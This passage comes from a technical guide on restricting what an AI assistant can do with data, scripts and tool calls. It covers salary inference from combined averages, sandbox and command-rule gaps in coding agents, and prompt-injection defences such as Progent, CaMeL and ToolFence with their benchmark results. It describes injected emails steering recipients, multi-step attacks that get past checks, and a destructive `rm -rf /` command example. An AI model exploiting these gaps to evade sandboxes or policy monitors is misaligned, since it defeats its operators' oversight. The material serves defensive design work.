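A stronger model can matter more than the enforcement method. Claude Opus 4.5 with retries reached 76.9% and 46.1% on the two benchmarks, but its leakage was 0.48% and 5.02%. For a closed model like this one, a validator can check the finished SQL against the column-use policies. Miyamoto and colleagues built their benchmarks in a similar way, using SQLGlot to extract each column and its role from the original queries.

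### Combining several permitted answers

Several permitted averages can reveal a forbidden salary. Suppose a team has five people and Maya may see average salaries. She learns that the average for all five is 60,000 and that the average for four of them is 58,000. The fifth person's salary is:

5 × 60,000 − 4 × 58,000 = 300,000 − 232,000 = 68,000

Each query passes the column-use test because `salary` appears only inside `AVG`. Maya may not be trying to discover anyone's salary. She might ask for the team's average and then for the average excluding the manager.

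A minimum group size prevents averages over one or two people, but a minimum of four would allow both of these queries. Raising it to five would block the second query, but the same subtraction works for groups of 100 and 99. Stonebraker and Wong used this argument against relying on a minimum size. They decided that preventing such combinations would require complex monitoring of the user's queries, so their system offered only averages over the whole table or over the rows the user could already see.

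An application could record the groups whose averages Maya has received and refuse a query whose group differs from an earlier one by only a few people. It would also have to check combinations of three or more answers, which becomes harder as the history grows. Keeping a separate history for each user wouldn't help if two analysts each received one of the averages and then shared them. With a shared history, the application would catch this, but one analyst's query could then block a colleague's.

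Differential privacy adds random noise to each result, so that changing one person's data has only a limited effect on the probability of any answer. The noise has to be large for small groups. If salaries range from 0 to 100,000, one person can change an average over five people by as much as 20,000, but an average over 5,000 people by only 20. Each answer reveals a little more, so the system also needs to limit the total revealed across queries. Miyamoto and colleagues treat both differential privacy and inference across queries as outside PCC-SQL's scope.

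For a team of five, Maya's employer would probably do better to publish a fixed set of averages for larger departments and keep `salary` Hidden from generated queries. Maya could read the approved figures but couldn't choose her own groups. The payroll team would still need to update the figures carefully, because the averages from before and after one person joins, together with the number of staff, reveal that person's salary.

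## Checking scripts and shell commands

A SQL query names the tables it reads, so a validator can list them before the query runs. A script might not name the files it opens, and it can use whatever its account can reach, including the network and other programs. Suppose Maya's employer lets the assistant write and run Python scripts and shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) on a company server. One folder on the server holds her reports and another holds the payroll files.

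### Why no checker can settle every script

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever send a file over the network. To see why, take any calculation that doesn't use the network, and write a program that performs it and then sends a file. The program sends the file only if the calculation finishes, so a checker that worked on every program could also tell whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method exists for questions of this kind. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every question about a program's behaviour whose answer is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others.

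These proofs rule out a checker that always gives the right answer. A checker can still be useful if it accepts only the scripts it can prove harmless, as long as the employer can tolerate it refusing some harmless ones.

In practice, missing information causes more trouble than the mathematics does. A script may take a file path from a variable and an address from a configuration file, or build a command from pieces of text and run it. The checker can't compare these values with a policy until they exist.

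### What analysis shows about ten lines of Python

Maya asks the assistant to upload this week's north report to the company's report site, and the model writes this:

```python
import json
import os
import urllib.request
config_file = "config.json"
with open(config_file) as f:
    url = json.load(f)["upload_url"]
path = os.environ["REPORT_FILE"]
with open(path, "rb") as f:
    data = f.read()
urllib.request.urlopen(url, data=data)
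```

The last line posts the file's contents to the address. The script does what Maya asked if `REPORT_FILE` contains `north.xlsx` and the address is the report site, but the same ten lines disclose salaries if `REPORT_FILE` contains the path of a payroll file.

A parser finds the two `open` calls and the call that uses the network. Data-flow analysis then follows each value from where it enters the program to where the program uses it:

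| | Parse tree | Data-flow analysis | Known only at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First file opened | the value of `config_file` | `config.json` | its contents |
| Second file opened | the value of `path` | the file that `REPORT_FILE` names | which file that is |
| Destination | the value of `url` | the `upload_url` entry in `config.json` | the address |
| Data sent | the value of `data` | everything in the second file | the north report or the salaries |

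The analysis shows that the script sends a whole file to an address supplied from outside the code. The employer could require approval for every script that does this, but the analysis can't show whether the file is Maya's report or the payroll file.

The application could look up both values just before the run and, as with `send_report`, use saved copies of the files. Another script might get its address from a web page it downloads halfway through, so the application couldn't look up the address before the run.

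Analysers usually report a problem whenever they can't rule one out, which leads to false alarms. *ZeroFalse* (2025) describes a program whose logic keeps a user's input out of a SQL query, but the analyser still reports that the input reaches the query. An analyser this cautious would warn about every upload Maya makes from a path stored in a variable.

### Allow-lists of commands and arguments

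An administrator can list the commands that the assistant may run. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each rule pairs the opening words of a command with a decision to allow it, ask about it or forbid it. If several rules match, the strictest applies. OpenAI lets its own engineers' agents run `gh pr view` and `gh pr list` without asking. Both commands read proposed code changes on GitHub.

The words in a command have to match the words in a rule in order. In an example from OpenAI's *Rules*, a rule for `gh pr view` doesn't cover `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, because `--repo` appears where the rule has `view`, although both commands only read a proposed change.

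A single shell line can also contain several commands. If the line consists of plain words joined by operators such as `&&` or `;`, Codex splits it and checks each command separately. A rule that allows `git add` therefore doesn't allow `git add . && rm -rf /`, whose second half deletes files across the whole disk. If the line contains a variable, a wildcard, a loop or a redirection, Codex doesn't try to interpret it and applies the rules to the whole line as a single call to the shell. So `git log > history.txt` can require approval even when `git log` doesn't.

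OpenCode, another coding agent, also examines file paths. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, OpenCode parses every shell command, identifies the paths in file-handling commands, and asks the user for approval before any of these commands accesses something outside the project. But this check doesn't cover files that a script opens while it runs, and OpenCode has no operating-system sandbox to restrict access to them.

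The main gap in any list of allowed commands is that a command doesn't always show what the program will do. A rule for `python upload.py` identifies Maya's script, but not the file it will send or the address it will send it to. The list works well for programs whose arguments determine what they do, but it also holds up harmless commands that nobody thought to include.

### Rules on imports and calls

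A validator can parse the script and reject particular modules and functions. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes 29 such checks on control programs written by a model. The six that concern security cover imports, file access, the functions `exec` and `eval`, which run text as code, and attributes with double underscores in their names, which expose Python's internals.

These bans suit a program that mostly does arithmetic. Maya's script has to read a file and send it over the network, so banning `open` or `urllib` would block every legitimate upload along with the harmful ones. If the employer permits both, the validator will accept the script whichever file it sends.

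The checks can also analyse the available code incorrectly. In one run of the control-program system, a security check raised warnings from the seventh version of the program onwards because it didn't recognise names defined in nested helper functions. A developer can fix that kind of bug, but improving the validator won't supply the value of `REPORT_FILE`.

### A restricted language

Instead of banning parts of Python, the employer could have the model write in a language without them. Codex's rule files use Starlark, which looks like Python but, according to OpenAI, can run without side effects such as changing files. Starlark also has no `while` loop and doesn't let functions call themselves, so every program eventually finishes.

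A program with no effects can't upload a report, so the employer would add a few approved functions, such as `read_report(name)` and `upload_report(file)`. Each function would check its arguments when the program calls it. The program could compute the file's name in any way, because the name would be known by the time of the check. If the functions are correct, these checks cover every file and address.

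The drawback of this language is that Maya couldn't use Python's libraries for statistics or charts, and somebody would have to write and review a new function for each new kind of task. A restricted Python interpreter would keep the familiar syntax, but ordinary Python objects contain links to the rest of the interpreter, and the developers of the restricted version would have to find and block all of them.

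### Analysers built for generated code

CodeShield is a static analyser that Meta released with its Llama 3 models to scan code written by language models. It has rules for more than 50 types of weakness in eight programming languages, according to Meta's *CodeShield*. It first runs a quick scan, which takes less than a tenth of a second, and then sends code that looks suspicious to a slower scan. In Meta's own systems, about 90% of cases needed only the quick scan.

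CodeShield is now part of LlamaFirewall, Meta's set of security scanners for AI systems. The separate CodeShield package has had no release since version 1.0.1 in April 2024, according to piwheels' *codeshield*. In April 2026, the newest LlamaFirewall version in PyPI's *recent updates for llamafirewall* was 1.0.3, from May 2025. Meta still had the code's repository open in June 2026, but an employer should check how current the rules are before relying on them.

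More importantly, these tools look for code that an attacker could exploit, such as a web form that passes text straight to a database. They don't check whether Maya is allowed to do what the code does. The upload script could have no exploitable weakness and still send out the salaries. *Agent Audit* (2026) notes that none of three common analysers, Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, treats a model's output as a possible source of harmful data.

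Static analysers perform poorly even at finding exploitable code. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep and Bandit on working Python programs written by three models. On one set of tasks, between 62.0% and 87.3% of the programs failed a security test, and the analysers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the failures. On another set, which its creators had chosen because analysers flag the solutions, the analysers caught 80.0% to 93.8% of the insecure programs, but a model acting as judge considered 39% to 52% of the flagged programs safe. The study didn't cover CodeShield, which also uses Semgrep rules. Its rule set is different, but similar gaps wouldn't be surprising.

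Sending the warnings back to the model can break working code. One set of tasks required a server to accept connections from other machines, which a Semgrep rule flags as risky. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions gave priority to the task. On the tasks chosen to trigger warnings, feedback from analysers significantly raised the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, but the judge found a significant security gain in only two. A script that passes after several rounds of corrections may therefore be no safer than the first version.

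### Dry runs

To do a dry run of Maya's upload, the application could copy the files into an isolated environment and replace `urlopen` with a function that records the address and the data without sending anything. The record would show which file the script tried to send and where.

Some commands have a built-in preview. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete. Codex's `codex execpolicy check` shows only the decision its rules produce for a command, not what the command would do.

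A dry run is reliable only if the real run takes the same path. The script might behave differently on another day, or after the report site sends a real reply. Even a harmless script will fail in the dry run if it can't continue without a real reply, for example because it needs an upload number from the site before it sends the file.

Running code in isolation can also reveal weaknesses that static checks miss. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) describes a three-stage pipeline that scans Python code, uses a model to reason about likely weaknesses, and then tries to exploit them inside isolated containers. This much testing makes more sense for code that will run every week than for a script Maya uses once.

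### Checking at the moment of effect

When the upload script reaches `open(path)`, `path` has a value that the operating system can check against a rule. A sandbox does its checking at this point, so nobody has to predict what the script will do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates the sandbox, which determines what Codex's commands can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. By default, commands have no network access and can usually change files only in the current workspace, which is the project folder.

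An administrator can adjust these limits in a profile. Using the settings in OpenAI's *Permissions*, a profile for Maya's reports could look like this:

```toml
default_permissions = "north-reports"

[permissions.north-reports]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.north-reports.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.north-reports.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.north-reports.network.domains]
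"reports.example.com" = "allow"
```

The built-in `:workspace` profile lets commands write to the workspace and temporary folders. The `:root` line blocks access to the rest of the disk, and the `:minimal` line restores read access to the system files that common tools need. The last line allows connections to the report site.

`open` fails if `REPORT_FILE` names a payroll file elsewhere on the disk, and the connection fails if the configuration file contains an unfamiliar address. OpenAI notes that the network rules also apply to any programs the script starts. On macOS, Codex refuses to run the command if the operating system can't enforce a profile.

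Codex asks for a review only when a command needs to cross the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, these cases include blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders and requests to run commands outside the sandbox. The reviewer may be a person or a second model. Maya can repeatedly rewrite her report and upload it to the usual site without a review, but uploading it to a new site requires one. The reviewer can then see the actual address, which wasn't in the script's text.

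The sandbox has no information about what Maya wanted, so if someone saves a payroll file in the workspace, the script can send it to the report site unless the administrator also denies access to that file. OpenAI adds that an allowed destination may not be trustworthy, and that connected apps, Model Context Protocol servers and browser tools have separate controls. Another risk is that a script Codex saves inside the sandbox may later run outside it as part of another job.

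Stopping a script partway can also leave its work half done. If Maya's script deletes last week's report and then tries to upload the new one to a blocked address, the old report is gone and the new one hasn't been uploaded. Checking the whole script before running it would have prevented the deletion, but only if the check could read the address.

Sandboxes also block legitimate work, mostly when a task needs a new capability. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about its coding agent, describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone must configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. People who tire of these interruptions tend to write permanent exceptions.

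### How one rule comes to permit everything

Suppose the upload script needs a folder outside the sandbox, and Maya's administrator is tired of approving it every week. A quick remedy is this Codex rule:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["python"],
    decision = "allow",
)
```

The rule lets every Python script run outside the sandbox without a review. Because the model writes the scripts, it can use them to read any file that its account can read, connect to any address and start any other program. OpenAI warns that broad rules for `python` or `curl`, a program for transferring data, often remove the sandbox's protection, and it recommends narrow rules, such as one for `pnpm run lint`.

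Even a narrow rule can let an agent run arbitrary code. `pnpm run lint` runs whatever command the project's settings file lists under the name "lint", and a coding agent can often edit that file. Anthropic counts the run commands of package managers such as pnpm among those that can execute arbitrary code, and concedes that any such list will be incomplete. An administrator who allows `pnpm run lint` outside the sandbox should make the settings file read-only for the agent.

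Software can steer people away from broad permission rules. When someone clicks "always allow" in OpenCode, it uses a table of about 130 entries that a language model generated to look up how many words of the command to keep in the rule. Approving one `git commit` this way therefore permits later commits but not every `git` command.

Broad rules are common in Claude Code. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It adds that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. Anthropic doesn't state what the 5% and 43% are percentages of, and the answer changes the result considerably:

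| Base of the 5% and 43% | Broad rule, among all active users | Broad rule, among users with any rule |
|---|---|---|
| All active users | 48% | 97% |
| Users who had written a rule | 24% | 48% |

The wording suggests that the percentages are of all active users, in which case only 1.5% had written only narrow rules. That seems low, given how often people want to permit one harmless command. Either way, roughly a quarter or more of active users had given up most of the protection that approvals provide. The figures come from an announcement of Anthropic's alternative to manual approval, and they don't show how often a broad rule let through something harmful.

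Besides relying on rules, users can avoid approvals by turning off the prompts. In the same data, 62% of users had at some point done this or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews actions, suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run until the user switches to another mode.

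Codex lets an administrator attach examples to a rule and checks them when it loads the rules file. Maya's administrator could allow `python upload.py`, make the script read-only and add `python other.py` as an example the rule must not match. If somebody later shortens the pattern to `python`, the example will match and Codex will catch the mistake before the rule takes effect.

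## Checking tool calls and their arguments

A tool call is easier to check than a script because it names one function, which a developer wrote in advance, and lists the arguments. What `send_report(recipient, file)` does is already known, so the remaining check is whether this recipient should get this file.

Suppose Maya's job includes sending statements to the company's customers in the north. Each statement is a PDF with its own number. She types, "Send Hartley Foods its September statement." The customer directory gives Hartley's address as `accounts@hartley.example`, and the statement is number 4417, so the correct call is:

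```
send_report("accounts@hartley.example", "statement-4417.pdf")
```

### Six checks on one call

The enforcement point can apply six checks in turn. Each call below passes every check in the rows above it and fails the one in its own row:

| Check | Call that fails it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May the assistant use this tool? | `delete_report("statement-4417.pdf")` | The request doesn't call for a deletion |
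| Do the arguments fit the schema? | `send_report("accounts@hartley.example")` | The file is missing |
| Do the values meet the rules? | `send_report("accounts@hartley.example", "payroll.xlsx")` | Only statements may go to customers |
| Does the record belong to the right person? | `send_report("accounts@hartley.example", "statement-4418.pdf")` | Statement 4418 is another customer's |
| Did each value come from an acceptable source? | `send_report("j.cole@hartley.example", "statement-4417.pdf")` | The address came from an email, not the directory |
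| Does the call fit the earlier calls and the budget? | The correct call, a second time | The assistant has already sent the statement |

A schema is the developer's description of a tool's arguments, usually in a format called JSON Schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "recipient": {"type": "string"},
    "file": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["recipient", "file"],
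  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `required` line catches the missing file, and the line after it rejects any argument that the developer didn't define. A schema can also specify that a string should be an email address, but many validators don't check this unless the developer turns on format checking.

Rules on values narrow the acceptable strings. Here, they could require the file name to match the pattern `^statement-[0-9]+\.pdf$` and the address to end in a customer's domain. The pattern needs the `^` and `$` because a JSON Schema pattern without them accepts any longer string that contains a match.

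Statement 4418 meets those rules because it is a real statement with a valid number. To find out whose it is, the enforcement point has to look it up:

```sql
SELECT customer_id
FROM statements
WHERE statement_id = 4418;
```

It then compares the answer with the customer who owns the recipient's address. Checking only Maya's permissions wouldn't be enough, because the other customer is also in the north and she is allowed to read both statements. In an assistant that customers use themselves, the check would use the customer ID from the signed-in session instead. Web developers call the lack of this check an insecure direct object reference. Testers can easily miss it because the tool works correctly whenever the number is right.

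The employer could avoid the problem by offering a narrower tool, such as `send_statement(customer, month)`. The tool would look up both the file and the address, so the model couldn't mismatch them.

The address `j.cole@hartley.example` may well belong to somebody at Hartley Foods, but that person may not be allowed to see the accounts. The application can't tell this from the address alone, so it has to record each value's provenance, meaning where it came from. When a lookup in the customer directory returns an address, the application saves it with the names of the tool and field that supplied it. It can then require a recipient's address to match one from the directory.

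Exact matching works for addresses and account numbers but not for a covering message, which the model writes from scratch. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates arguments that decide what an action affects, such as the recipient, file or amount, from those that only carry content. Its system requires proof of origin for the first kind and screens suspicious content in the second.

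To enforce the budget, the application should keep a counter and deduct a use in the same step as the check, or two simultaneous calls could both pass. It should count recipients as well as calls, because one call can include hundreds of addresses. Rules about earlier calls can also require a prior step, such as the finance team approving the statement, or forbid the assistant from sending anything outside the company after it has read payroll data.

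Liao and colleagues tested these later checks with 82 unauthorised calls that fitted their schemas. Each call used a value from the wrong source, exceeded the permitted scope, came too early or repeated an earlier action. TraceGrant refused all of them, but it refused only about 11% when its checks on individual calls were switched off. The team wrote the calls and submitted them directly to the enforcement point, so the test is evidence of what a schema misses but doesn't measure how often a model would propose such calls.

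### Progent's rules over names and arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, express the first three checks as rules over tool names and arguments. Each rule has an effect (`allow` or `forbid`), a tool, conditions on the arguments and a fallback for blocked calls. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error to the model. In notation close to theirs, and leaving out the fallbacks, a policy for Maya's request might be:

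```
forbid send_report
when { not (file match "^statement-[0-9]+\.pdf$") }

allow find_customer
when { name == "Hartley Foods" }

allow send_report
when { recipient == "accounts@hartley.example"
       and file == "statement-4417.pdf" }
```

Progent evaluates a call as follows:

1. It selects the rules for the tool that the call names.
2. It tests the `forbid` rules and blocks the call if one applies.
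3. It tests the `allow` rules and runs the call if one applies.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

The `forbid` rule blocks the call with `payroll.xlsx`. It doesn't block the call with statement 4418, but the `allow` rule names a different file, so Progent blocks that call by default. The correct call runs, and it would run a second time too because the rules have no counter.

Maya didn't type the address or the statement number, so somebody or something has to put them into the policy. Progent has a model write the first policy from the request and the list of tools, then propose updates as results come in. Some tool results contain a stranger's text, which could persuade the model to propose a harmful update, so Progent compares each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

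A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver checks whether a policy update grants new permissions by searching for a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. Suppose the first policy allows the model to look up Hartley Foods and send a statement to any recipient. After the lookup, the model proposes limiting the recipient to the address in the directory. The solver finds no newly allowed call, so the update takes effect. If an email then leads the model to propose adding `j.cole@hartley.example` as a recipient, the solver finds a newly allowed call, and the update needs approval.

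If the first policy allows any recipient, the assistant could send the statement to the wrong person before the lookup narrows the rule. If the policy allows only the lookup, adding `send_report` later counts as an expansion and needs approval. In tests by Shi and colleagues, only 6% of updates were expansions.

An organisation can also write fixed rules that take priority over the generated ones. Under the published algorithm, a call that matches no fixed rule goes to the generated policy, which may allow it. Maya's employer would therefore need explicit `forbid` rules for everything outside her entitlement, including salaries. Cedar, by contrast, would deny access to salaries if no rule mentioned them.

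### CaMeL's separation of plan and data

Progent's rules check an argument's value but don't record where that value came from. CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025), tracks the source of every value and keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the work.

It uses two models. One receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, without seeing any emails or documents. The other reads the untrusted data but can't call tools. If Maya asked the assistant to use the address in Hartley's latest email, the plan might look like this:

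```python
email = latest_email("Hartley Foods")
address = ask_reader(
    "Which address should receive statements?", email)
send_report(address, "statement-4417.pdf")
```

An interpreter runs the program. Text in the email can't add a fourth step, because the model that wrote the steps never receives it. But the email can still determine `address`. The interpreter therefore tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and passes the tags on to any value computed from it. Before `send_report` runs, a rule can block an address whose tag traces back to an email. Here Maya asked for that address, so the rule might instead require her confirmation.

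The planning model has to write the steps before anyone knows what the data contains. This suits a request for a particular statement but not "do whatever Hartley's email asks", because the email contains the necessary steps.

### One call through ToolFence

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, keep the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each call after seeing the previous result. Before the loop starts, a separate model turns the request into capabilities, which here are permissions for particular calls. That model sees only the request and tool schemas that the operator has reviewed. For Maya's request, the capability for `send_report` could contain:

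| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Effect | communication |
| `recipient` | a value from the `email` field that `find_customer` returned |
| `file` | a value from the `file` field that `find_statement` returned |
| Budget | one use |

If Maya had typed the address herself, the capability would record that exact address. The capability can let the agent fill in arguments that don't affect permissions, such as a message's subject line.

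The call then goes through these steps:

1. Ordinary software replaces the effect label with the one in its reviewed list of tools, so the model can't pass off a message as a read.
2. The agent calls `find_customer` and `find_statement`. ToolFence stores the results as evidence, which can supply a value but can't create a capability.
3. The agent proposes `send_report` with Hartley's address and statement 4417.
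4. A monitor that contains no language model checks the call against the capability.
5. If the call passes, the monitor reserves the single use and the tool runs.
6. Confirmation that the message went out spends the use. Confirmation that it didn't go out restores the use. If the outcome is unclear, the use stays reserved until someone establishes what happened.

The test in step 4 is

StageOK ∧ ToolEffectOK ∧ BindOK ∧ (κ > 0)

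A call is allowed only if the task has reached the right stage, the tool and effect match, every argument satisfies its source rule, and κ, the number of uses left, is above zero. If the agent proposes `j.cole@hartley.example`, `BindOK` is false because `find_customer` never returned that address. If the agent repeats the correct call, it is rejected because κ is zero.

A source check doesn't replace an ownership check, because if `find_statement` returned a list containing both 4417 and 4418, both would count as values from the right field. For lists, TraceGrant requires a fixed rule that selects exactly one record, such as "customer is Hartley Foods and month is September".

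If the first set of capabilities leaves out a step the task needs, ToolFence sends the proposed call to a reviewing model, which can approve a new capability. The agent then has to propose the call again, and the monitor checks it as before.

### Policies written before deployment

In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), developers write the policy. A rule for `send_report` could allow one use within 30 seconds, require an earlier customer lookup and mark `recipient` as a protected argument. Developers also label the request and certain application fields as trusted, and free text such as emails as untrusted. AgentCap refuses a protected value if it appears only in untrusted text, so an address that appears in both a trusted field and an email is still acceptable.

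If the call passes, AgentCap issues a signed token for it, and a gateway checks the token before running the tool. The policy can also forbid combinations of permissions, such as reading sensitive data and sending messages outside the company in the same session. Each refusal lowers the agent's trust score, and by default three refusals in a row suspend the agent. This rule would also suspend an agent that keeps making the same unintentional mistake.

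AgentCap's developers can analyse the whole policy before using it. In a customer-service example, the analysis showed that no agent could ever use `delete_customer`, because the permission it required conflicted with another rule.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft the policy before deployment, using descriptions of the tools, examples of ordinary tasks and records of attacks that got past earlier drafts. A solver then searches for any combination of facts under which the draft would break a listed safety condition. Administrators review the result, and the rules stay fixed from then on.

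At run time, however, a model supplies some of the facts that ActGov's rules use, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If the model mislabels the source of `j.cole@hartley.example`, correct rules can still allow the call. ToolFence avoids this error by comparing the address with stored tool results.

The five designs differ in who writes the policy and what the writer sees:

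| System | Who writes the policy | What the writer sees | What the system tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, for each request; people can add fixed rules | The request and tools, then tool results | The current set of allowed calls |
| CaMeL | A model writes the plan; developers write rules for data | The planning model sees only the request and tools | The source and permitted readers of each value |
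| ToolFence | A model, for each request; a second model reviews additions | The request and reviewed schemas | Sources, task stage and uses left |
| AgentCap | Developers, before deployment | Tool schemas and expected tasks | Sources, earlier permissions, uses left and trust |
| ActGov | A model drafts and administrators approve, before deployment | Tool descriptions, sample tasks and past attacks | Sources, history and the intended target |

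Usually nobody reads a policy written for a single request before it takes effect.

### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection with four simulated settings: office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. The version that Liao and colleagues describe has 97 user tasks and pairs each with the attacks for its setting, which makes 949 cases. Programs score whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal came about. The main measures are:

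- clean utility, the share of user tasks completed without an attack
- utility under attack, the share completed when an attack is present
- attack success, the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal came about.

AgentDojo assumes that users are allowed to have whatever they request, so it doesn't test whether a system would stop Maya from sending herself the payroll file.

These results come from each system's own developers:

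| System and model | Attack success, without → with | Clean utility, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | reported as maintained |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 81.4% → 78.4% |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0.0% | down 7.2 points |
| ActGov, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0.0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
| TraceGrant, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.6% → 0.0% | 85.3% → 80.7% |

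The rows aren't directly comparable because the models, attacks and test cases differ. Without protection, a third of the attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in AgentCap's test, while 6% of the attacks on DeepSeek-v4-pro succeeded in ActGov's. ActGov therefore had far fewer successful attacks to prevent.

Progent's 1.0% attack success rate reflects how well the model wrote and updated the policy. It doesn't depend on the solver, because Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically in that test to imitate a careless user. The rate was 2.5% with only the first policy and no updates, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion. The team left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards another legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that use only permitted calls.

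Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each AgentCap test once. They wrote the policies after seeing the benchmark's user tasks and didn't change them in response to the results. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o changed arguments that the policy didn't protect. Others used unlabelled fields, or aimed only to change the text of the agent's answer. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, AgentCap reduced attack success with GPT-5.4 from 12.0% to zero, but utility under attack also fell, from 73.0% to 65.4%.

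For ToolFence, Li and colleagues averaged results across six kinds of attack. In a separate test with a Llama model, removing the checks on argument sources raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the option to add capabilities during a task, the agent completed 35.8% of tasks under attack, down from 44.3% and below the 40.1% it completed with no defence.

ToolFence did much worse against attacks that take many steps. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of these attacks, 29.4% still succeeded with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3%. An attacker can spread instructions over several records so that a harmful action looks like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewing model may then grant too broad a permission.

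Li and colleagues also tried 285 unauthorised calls while adding ToolFence's checks one at a time. The tool check stopped 31 calls, the source check stopped another 23, and the stage and budget checks stopped 113 each. Five got through, and no check refused any of the 227 legitimate calls. The team deliberately included repeated calls and calls at the wrong stage, so the counts don't show which fault is most common, but they do show that each check catches faults the others miss.

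Zhang and colleagues developed ActGov's policies on half of the benchmark's attack pairs and tested them on the other half. When they moved a policy to a different benchmark, it still stopped every attack but also blocked most of the legitimate work. On AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 76.7% of clean tasks without a defence, 60.0% with a policy developed for AgentDyn and 10.0% with one developed for AgentDojo. An employer who adds new tools to Maya's assistant will probably need to revise a policy like this.

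### Reruns by other teams

Several of these teams also ran Progent or CaMeL for comparison, and found larger losses of utility than Shi and colleagues report for Progent. These are the clean-utility figures on AgentDojo:

| Team and model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, GPT-4o | 81.4% | 68.0% | not tested |
| Liao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.3% | 73.6% | 75.3% |
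| Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 87.8% | 81.6% | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-max | 66.3% | not tested | 43.1% |

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao blame Progent's loss on generated policies that limited arguments to values the model had expected, which blocked legitimate calls with other values. That explanation is plausible, but every team in the table compared Progent or CaMeL with its own system.

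CaMeL's measured losses range from 10 to 67 percentage points. The models differ, and Zhang and colleagues adapted CaMeL to fit their test software, so the figures reflect the adaptations as much as the design. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that its own simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent, which checked shell commands, gave no clear protection, but it limits that conclusion to those versions. In Li and colleagues' test, CaMeL took about 13 times as long as an unprotected agent, and ToolFence took 1.6 times as long.

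According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026), most defences of this kind had been tested only against fixed sets of attacks, not against attackers who adapt to the defence, although Progent's developers had run some adaptive tests. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that fixed attacks often make defences look stronger than they are, but Progent held up well in AutoDojo's tests.

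### When the policy itself is wrong

A fixed check enforces a policy even when the policy is wrong. Suppose Maya writes, "Send Hartley's statement to everyone who needs it," and the model produces a policy that allows any recipient. If the agent then picks a former contact from the customer directory, the call passes the checks on the tool, the schema, the file's owner and the source of the address, and the log records it as authorised.

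Hiding emails and tool results from the model that writes the policy prevents a stranger from influencing it, but the model can still misread the user's request. Liao and colleagues checked for such errors in TraceGrant by comparing 97 generated policies with reference policies that two people had prepared without seeing the generated ones. Of the generated policies, 86 matched the references, six differed only in form, five were too strict and none was too permissive.

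Zero errors in 97 is a good result, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. AgentDojo's tasks also come with a known correct sequence of calls, which helped the annotators decide what each policy should allow, whereas a request such as "send it to everyone who needs it" has no known correct sequence.

ActGov's tests also suggest that generated policies are more often too strict than too permissive. Zhang and colleagues had three models write policies without human review, then ran the same agent with each model's policy. Attack success stayed below 1% with all three, but clean utility was 53% with the best policy and about 30% with the other two. Maya will at least see a refusal, but she may never learn that a policy allowed too much.

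Automatic analysis finds only some of these errors. All 97 TraceGrant policies passed a structural analysis, including the five that were too strict, because a policy can be consistent and still not match the request. Progent's solver compares each policy with the previous one, so a later policy can pass and still be too broad if the first one was. ActGov's solver tests only the safety conditions that someone has listed.

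The user's request can also contain the harmful value. All five calls that got past ToolFence came from one task, in which the request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The user's request is the most trusted source in ToolFence, so no check on sources could have caught the number. The company could require a separate confirmation for a new payee, or compare the account with one it has already verified.

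Because these designs trust the user's request, they are unsuitable as the only check on that user's permissions. If Maya asks the assistant to email her the payroll file, a model that turns her request into a policy will probably allow it. Her own permissions still have to limit what the generated policy can allow.

Maya can catch some of the remaining errors herself if the assistant shows her the recipients' names and addresses before it sends anything. For example, she can see that one recipient left Hartley Foods last year. She probably won't notice that a rule contains `recipient match ".*"`, which accepts any address.

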